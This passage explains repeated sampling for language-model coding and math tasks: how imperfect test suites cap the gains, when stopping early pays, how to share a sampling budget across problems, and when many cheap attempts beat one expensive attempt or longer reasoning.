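In the formula, success never falls as N grows. More samples can still do harm if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing, as when a faulty program goes into use. Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. The expected value on one problem is

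value = (1 − (1 − s)^N) · (tp − c·f(1 − p))/s.

Only the first factor depends on N, and it always rises with N. Each extra sample therefore raises the value if tp is greater than c·f(1 − p) and lowers it if tp is smaller. With t = 1, f = 0.05 and c = 1, a problem with p = 0.1 is worth unlimited attempts, and one with p = 0.01 is not worth attempting. If sampling is free, no single problem has a best N between zero and infinity.

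A benchmark can have one, because it mixes problems of both kinds. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a model of this with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The formula then gives these average values:

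| Samples N | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.472 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.434 | 0.154 |
| limit | 0.716 | 0.432 | 0.149 |

When the penalty for a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, two samples are best. When the penalty is twice the benefit, one sample is best, and when it is ten times the benefit, the system should not answer. One or two samples solve most of the easy problems. After that, nearly all the new answers are for hard problems, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right.

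The best N is a compromise because the system doesn't know which problems are hard. With c = 1, a system that could recognise and skip the hard problems would reach 0.538 instead of 0.472. Rejections provide some of that information. In this model, if the verifier has rejected two programs for the same problem, there is a 97% probability that the problem is hard.

For the same reason, an answer accepted after many rejections deserves less trust. In the model, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in real mathematics samples. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong where two attempts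 were enough, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models gave much lower estimates, 24% and 13% for the last group, so auditing a verifier with another model can badly understate its errors.

### Weak models with weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues' main experiment measured how often programs pass a benchmark's tests without being correct. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, have few tests per problem. Other researchers had built extended versions with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. They had at least 200 samples per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

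One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program from the small model CodeGen-6B also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones. Programs that passed only the original tests tended to be less readable, with poorer naming and commenting.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For some of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single sample. More attempts can raise a model's success rate only to that share, so under these tests such a model could never match one attempt by GPT-4o.

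Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is different from f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar calculated f from the same samples and found the opposite trend, with f higher for the stronger model. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler and more of them fall on problems with poor tests. A strong model can still have a smaller share of wrong programs among those accepted, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. With illustrative values of p, 12% of accepted programs are wrong when f = 0.015 and p = 0.1, but only 3% are wrong when f = 0.31 and p = 0.9.

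Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect of penalties directly, using up to 200 samples per HumanEval problem. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they describe the best number as "often fewer than 10", but it depends heavily on the penalty and the model. For Code Llama at low penalties, it was much higher because the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts. They do not explain the difference.

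### Newer models and stronger tests

The limit applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. The specific numbers may not hold for newer models, because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier and from test suites known to be sparse. Iyengar's 2026 analysis reuses the same HumanEval samples, so it can't show what happens with current models. Bae also leaves open whether the effects in that study would be as large for frontier reasoning models.

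Better tests can raise the limit a great deal. When DeepMind's researchers built CodeContests, they read one program that passed the collected tests for each of 50 problems and found that 62% were wrong. After they added generated tests, bringing the average to about 200 per problem, and dropped problems with too few tests, the figure fell to 4%. However, 46% of accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow.

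Even the few public tests in a problem statement can work well. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests of CodeContests and found that the false positive rate was zero on most problems and high on a few. In Hu's LiveCodeBench experiment with the newer Qwen3.6-35B, choosing by public tests came within 3.6 percentage points of an oracle. That gap leaves much less room for false acceptances than in the HumanEval results, but Hu drew only five samples per problem, and larger batches would give wrong programs more chances to pass.

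A stronger model has a higher p, which raises the limit. But Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs also passed more often on MBPP and CodeContests, which lowers it. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore measure f again. With a numerical scorer, raising the acceptance threshold can compensate for a higher f, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to raise.

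So the evidence supports a limit on what repeated sampling can gain with imperfect tests, but not a general rule to stop before ten samples. On problems that a current model solves half the time, a decent test suite accepts few wrong answers relative to correct ones. The older results are still a fair warning about problems the model rarely solves (small p), where people are most tempted to draw thousands of samples.

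### How coding systems choose

Coding systems rarely return an arbitrary program that passes the tests. AlphaCode typically had only one or two example tests per problem, and thousands of its programs could pass them. Its developers wanted more tests but had no correct outputs for new inputs, so they trained a second model to write only the inputs. AlphaCode runs the programs on these inputs and groups those whose outputs match, without needing the correct outputs. Correct programs should all produce the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many ways, so programs in the largest groups are the most likely to be correct.

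Without the example tests, drawing more samples didn't help, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand. With a million samples filtered by the example tests, the largest model solved 31.8% of the validation problems, and grouping raised this to 34.2%. In ten real contests, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average with the limit of ten submissions and in the top 48.8% without it.

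A bug report on GitHub often comes with no test at all, so the system has to write its own. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, describe a system that does this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues that human annotators had checked. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a test script that tries to reproduce the bug, then an edit to fix it. It revises both after seeing the results of running them. The script should fail before the edit and pass after it.
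2. The system repeats this ten times per issue, which gives ten edits and ten tests.
3. It runs every test on every edit and keeps the three edits that pass the most tests.
4. The model writes further tests to tell these three apart, looks at the results and picks one.

Running every test on every edit matters because a model that misunderstands an issue may write a wrong edit together with a test that approves it. A test from another attempt has a better chance of exposing the mistake, unless most attempts share the misunderstanding. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the selection methods compared as follows:

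| Selection from ten edits | Issues solved |
| --- | --- |
| Random edit | 45.8% |
| Model reads the edits and picks one | 52.0% |
| Edit that passes the most tests | 53.0% |
| Model picks from the top three | 55.6% |
| Model writes new tests, then picks from the top three | 57.4% |
| Oracle | 69.8% |

The full method scores about halfway between choosing an edit at random and choosing with the oracle. Combining tests with the model's judgement works better than using either alone, presumably because they make different mistakes.

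Selection was harder when Ehrlich and colleagues combined the final edits of five systems. Together, the edits covered 80.8% of the issues. Choosing among them at random solved 60.9%, and the selection method solved 66.2%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to 80.8%. The best single system solved 62.8%, so the selection method still did better than any of the five alone.

### When the benchmark's own tests are wrong

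So far, a separate, better test has determined which answers are correct. If the same faulty tests both select and grade the answers, every wrong answer they accept is counted as correct, and the measured success rate is 1 − (1 − s)^k instead of pass@k. With p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.05, the measured rate at k = 10 is 46%, while the true pass@10 is 10%. If the tests accept one wrong answer in a thousand, even a problem that the model can never solve will appear solved 63% of the time after 1,000 attempts.

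Flaky tests, which give different results on different runs, cause a similar error. Brown and colleagues found them in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, where even the benchmark's own reference solutions occasionally failed. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so programs that didn't sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others. If each of 250 edits has a 2% chance of passing by luck, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. An evaluator can catch this by rerunning the tests several times on each edit that passes.

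Tests can also reject correct programs, as Brown and colleagues found on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem specifies a positive number, because a program created them by altering older inputs. A model can still pass such tests if one of its correct programs happens to produce the expected output, so part of the rise in pass@k on these problems comes from these chance matches.

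Extended tests have faults too. Stroebl and colleagues left out 28 MBPP problems where every program, from any model, that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. They traced most of these failures to a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. They also dropped 14 HumanEval and 29 MBPP problems where some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones.

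## When another sample is worth its cost

A system can fix its number of samples in advance, or check each sample as it arrives and stop at the first correct one. Stopping early saves money, but it requires a verifier and takes longer because the samples can't all run at once. The value of one more sample also differs between the two approaches.

### Fixing the number in advance

After k samples of a problem, one more helps only if the first k all fail and the new one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. The average of this over the problems is pass@(k + 1) − pass@k, the slope of the pass@k curve. If a solution is worth V and a sample costs w, one more sample of every problem pays for itself as long as

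V · (average of p(1 − p)^k) > w.

If a solution is worth $1 and a sample costs $0.01, the best fixed number of samples per problem is 11 for the three Codex problems from the first section, which have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The eleventh sample adds an average of 0.0104 solutions per problem, which is worth slightly more than the sample costs, but the twelfth adds only 0.0089. Most of the eleventh sample's value comes from the middle problem, because ten samples almost always solve the easy one and a single sample rarely solves the hard one.

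The gain from each extra sample can fall quickly. When GPT-5 attempted FrontierMath, the second run on every problem produced one newly solved problem for about every 19 runs, while runs 17 to 32 produced one for every 1,000-plus runs.

If the failure rate after k samples follows a power law A·k^(−b), one more sample lowers it by about bA·k^(−b − 1). If a success is worth V and each sample costs w, the best number of samples to fix in advance is roughly (bAV/w)^(1/(b + 1)). With b = 0.3, making samples ten times cheaper justifies taking only about six times as many.

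### Stopping at the first success

Now suppose the system has a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, and stops as soon as a sample passes. If p is known, failures give no reason to stop. The next sample succeeds with probability p whether none or a thousand have failed, so it is worth drawing whenever

pV > w.

The factor (1 − p)^k has gone because the system pays for the next sample only if all the earlier ones failed.

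With p = 0.02 and the same prices, the best fixed number of samples is 35, which solves the problem 51% of the time for an average profit of $0.16. A system that stops at the first success always solves the problem eventually, after 50 samples on average, for an average profit of $0.50. Its cost is less predictable, since it needs more than 100 samples 13% of the time.

### When failures are evidence

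In practice p is unknown, and each failure makes a low p more likely. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution. After k failures it follows Beta(α, β + k), so the next sample succeeds with probability α/(α + β + k). Sampling stops paying after

αV/w − α − β

failures. This rule looks only one sample ahead, but it is optimal here. The chance of success falls with every failure, so if the next sample isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

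With a Beta(0.5, 1.5) prior, a solution worth $1 and samples at $0.01, the system should stop after 48 failures:

| Failures so far | Chance that the next sample succeeds | Expected profit from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | $0.24 |
| 10 | 4.2% | $0.032 |
| 48 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5% | −$0.005 |

This policy solves 84% of problems and takes about 14 samples on average. The best fixed number, 13 samples per problem, solves only 70%. The fixed policy wastes most of its samples on problems it has already solved, and the sequential policy uses those samples on unsolved problems instead.

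The stopping point depends heavily on the prior. If a fifth of the problems are impossible and the rest follow the same Beta distribution, the system should stop after 23 failures instead of 48. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers is another reason to stop earlier.

### Sharing a budget among problems

A developer with 1,000 attempts to spend on 300 GitHub issues usually wants to fix as many issues as possible, whichever ones they are. *More Bang for the Buck* measures this with coverage@cost, the expected number of different problems solved after a given total number of attempts. Its method, Reset-and-Discard (ReD), treats the problems as a queue:

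1. Attempt the problem at the front of the queue once.
2. If the attempt succeeds, discard the problem.
3. If it fails, move the problem to the back.
4. Continue until the budget or the queue runs out.

The next attempt therefore always goes to a problem with the fewest failures, where success is most likely if the problems looked alike at the start. The paper proves that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more problems on average.

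With N problems, n rounds of ReD solve N · pass@n of them on average. Each round attempts only the unsolved problems, so the expected number of attempts is

N · [1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@(n − 1))].

For 100 problems whose success rates follow the Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution, 13 rounds solve about 70 problems with about 640 attempts if each round samples only the unsolved ones. Sampling every problem 13 times would take 1,300 attempts.

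The paper compares ReD with "solve-to-completion", which keeps attempting one problem until it succeeds and only then starts the next. If the failure rate follows a power law with an exponent b below 1, a randomly chosen problem takes infinitely many attempts on average. The number of problems that solve-to-completion solves then grows only as the budget to the power b, whereas under ReD it grows in proportion to the budget until fresh problems run out. The table gives the share of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved:

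| Benchmark | Attempts per problem, on average | Solve-to-completion | ReD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1 | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | 3 | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| HumanEval | 5 | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (first 500 questions) | 1 | 10.4% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (first 500 questions) | 5 | 50.3% | 87.0% |

ReD solved a quarter of 266 SWE-bench Lite issues with 922 attempts, while solve-to-completion needed 16,165. The comparison used agent runs that Brown's group had published.

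These gains are large mainly because solve-to-completion is a poor policy that few developers would choose. A more sensible policy gives each problem up to n attempts and stops early if one succeeds. If the budget covers the whole benchmark, this policy makes the same attempts as n rounds of ReD in a different order, so it solves the same number of problems. ReD's practical advantages are that nobody has to choose n and that it has solved as many problems as possible if the budget runs out early. The paper also reports much lower coverage for turns of two, four and eight attempts, but its figures look as if each problem used up its whole turn even after a success.

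ReD still leads when the verifier is imperfect, but by less. When the verifier accepts 8% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones, the lead on GSM8K at one attempt per problem shrinks from 48 points to 17. False acceptances help solve-to-completion here because they let it move on from hard problems sooner.

### When checking costs more than sampling

Stopping at the first success makes sense when samples are quick to check. If a test suite takes an hour or an expert has to read a proof, a system may do better to generate many samples, rank them with a fast scorer and verify only the most promising. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) worked out the best policy for this case in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*.

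Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a sample, v the cost of verifying it, and J the lowest expected total cost of finding a verified solution. If a sample with a given score passes verification with probability h, verifying it costs v and saves J with probability h. The system should therefore verify the sample if hJ > v and otherwise discard it and draw another. J is the value for which

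average of max(hJ − v, 0) = g,

so the average net saving from a fresh sample equals the cost of generating it.

For example, suppose a sample costs 1 and a check costs 10. One sample in ten gets a high score, and these samples pass half the time, while the others pass 2% of the time. The formula gives a cost per solution of J = 40, so a sample is worth checking only if its chance of passing is above 10/40, or 25%. Checking every sample would cost about 162 per solution, four times as much. If a check cost only 0.1, the system should check every sample.

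In practice, h and the frequency of each score are unknown, so Dughmi and colleagues propose ADAP, which works in stages with growing budgets. Each stage draws new samples, adds them to the unverified ones from earlier stages, and verifies those with the highest scores. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum. This bound is too loose to be very useful for predicting cost, but it applies to every solvable problem, however hard.

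They tested ADAP on 27 contest mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, with each check costing as much as ten samples. A fixed policy that solved every problem cost 2.5 times as much as ADAP on mathematics and 5.1 times as much on programming, even when its sample and check counts were chosen in hindsight for each ordering of the samples.

At the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88.0% of the programming trials. But the tests included only problems with at least one correct sample. ADAP stops only when it finds a solution, so it would run forever on a problem it can't solve. A real system would also need a budget limit.

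### Stopping a vote early

A system that chooses its answer by voting can stop sampling once more samples are unlikely to change the winner, even without a verifier to identify the first correct answer. If the first nine of 16 planned votes agree, the other seven can't change the result. Adaptive voting rules stop sooner, with a small risk that the lead would have changed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, ran many such rules on the same answers, 16 from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 80 GSM8K and 80 MATH questions. Early-stopping self-consistency (ESC) stops when a small group of consecutive answers all agree, here a group of three. MARS stops when the lead is larger than a cautious estimate of how far later votes could shift it:

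| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Average samples | MATH accuracy | Average samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 4 | 86.2% | 4 | 62.5% | 4 |
| Always 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% | 8 |
| Always 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
| ESC | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| MARS | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 7.7 |

ESC matched the accuracy of 16 votes with 73% fewer samples on GSM8K and 62% fewer on MATH. The savings come from questions where one answer is clearly ahead. The number of samples needed to identify the leading answer reliably scales as one over the square of its margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many samples.

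These rules stop as quickly on a wrong answer as on a right one that the model gives equally often. Unanimous early votes are therefore a good reason to stop sampling, but weak evidence that the answer is correct.

BARS, the rule that Liu and colleagues propose, can also decline to answer when the votes are too divided. On MATH it answered half the questions and got 82.5% of those right. Compared with always taking 16 votes, it avoided 14 wrong answers but lost 26 right ones, so declining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good. With 80 questions per benchmark, the accuracy gain is within the margin of error.

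### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

A budget that buys one attempt from a strong model may buy dozens from a cheap one. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a simple rule for a single problem. A budget B buys B/w attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(B/w). The best choice is therefore the model with the highest

−log(1 − p)/w.

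This rule maximises the chance of success within a fixed budget. A system that keeps going until it succeeds spends w/p on average, so it minimises that cost by using the model with the highest p/w. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a strong model succeeds 90% of the time at $10 per attempt, and a cheap one succeeds 10% of the time at $1. The strong model is better on a $10 budget, because ten attempts with the cheap model have only a 65% chance of at least one success. If there is no spending limit, a solution from the cheap model costs $10 on average, compared with $11.11 from the strong one.

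Both rules require the value of p for the specific problem, and a benchmark average is not a substitute. A cheap model may be the better value on easy problems but useless on hard ones. To choose between models for a whole benchmark, a developer should compare their pass@k curves at equal cost.

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is from 2024, when Brown and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Lite with the same agent software. Five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The comparison favours the cheaper model because an issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the hidden tests, whereas a real system would have had to pick one attempt.

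Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, removed that advantage. Their system chose among eight programs from a model with 7 billion parameters using only the visible tests, with token probabilities to break ties, and hidden tests then graded the choice. They compared it with one program from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed advantage of 7B | Energy advantage of 7B |
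| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

On MBPP+, eight attempts by the 7B model took only 1.7 times as long as one and gave 93% of the improvement that 50 attempts did, while 50 attempts took 8.9 times as long as one. Eight attempts add so little time because a chip serving one user spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and samples generated together share each read. The advantage shrinks on a server that already handles many users at once, and it may disappear for a customer who pays by the token.

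More attempts also help little on problems that the small model almost never solves. With 50 attempts per problem on LiveCodeBench, the 7B model solved 37.1% of the problems at least once, and the 32B model solved 42.9%. The 32B model would also improve with eight attempts, so the table shows how to match its single-attempt accuracy cheaply, not how to get the highest accuracy.

A low price per token can also be misleading for agents. On *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up large codebases, the more expensive models ranked best even after weighting by cost, partly because weaker models often used more tokens per task.

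### More samples or longer reasoning

The same money can also pay for longer reasoning in a single attempt. Galanti and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B of the same size, one trained to reason at length and one to answer directly. Times are for a batch of 40 problems:

| Benchmark | Direct, eight attempts | Time | Reasoning, one attempt | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 79.3% | 53 s | 79.5% | 124 s |
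| HumanEval+ | 89.9% | 137 s | 91.2% | 84 s |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.0% | 199 s | 51.7% | 186 s |

Neither direct nor reasoning attempts are more accurate in every case, and most of the differences are small. Reasoning has a much clearer advantage at larger budgets on LiveCodeBench. Fifty direct attempts took 468 seconds and scored 52.6%, no better than eight direct attempts. Eight reasoning attempts took 578 seconds and scored 62.2%. Once extra samples stop helping, using more time for each one can still improve accuracy.

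Longer reasoning can also make a cheap model competitive with a stronger one. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents searched for bugs that maintainers had fixed. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna increased the share of bugs it found from 5.3% to 17.3% and the cost from $8 to $131. At its highest setting, it found more bugs than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, with fewer false alarms and at less than a fifth of the cost. Sol at high effort found 20.8% but cost $1,185. Each setting had only one run, so small differences mean little.

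Starting again can work better than extending a single line of work. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent attempts, combined by majority vote, with attempts that each built on the previous ones. The independent attempts did better on AIME 2025 for all three models tested. Dong and Shigida also found that independent samples solved more of 216 Codeforces programming problems than an agent that could run and debug its code, at every budget up to $2 per problem. However, the contest judge checked every independent sample, while each agent run counted as one attempt. The problems were also self-contained, so the result may not apply to work in a large codebase, where an agent has to explore and test.

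With so many exceptions, a small trial is a better guide than a general rule. Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that uses such a trial to choose a combination of models, samples and checks. It takes a few dozen graded samples for each problem in a trial set, estimates how often each model succeeds and how often the verifier errs, and predicts the success rate of every combination that fits the budget. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. SPLIT can still choose well when its predictions are inaccurate, because an error that raises or lowers them all equally doesn't change their ranking.
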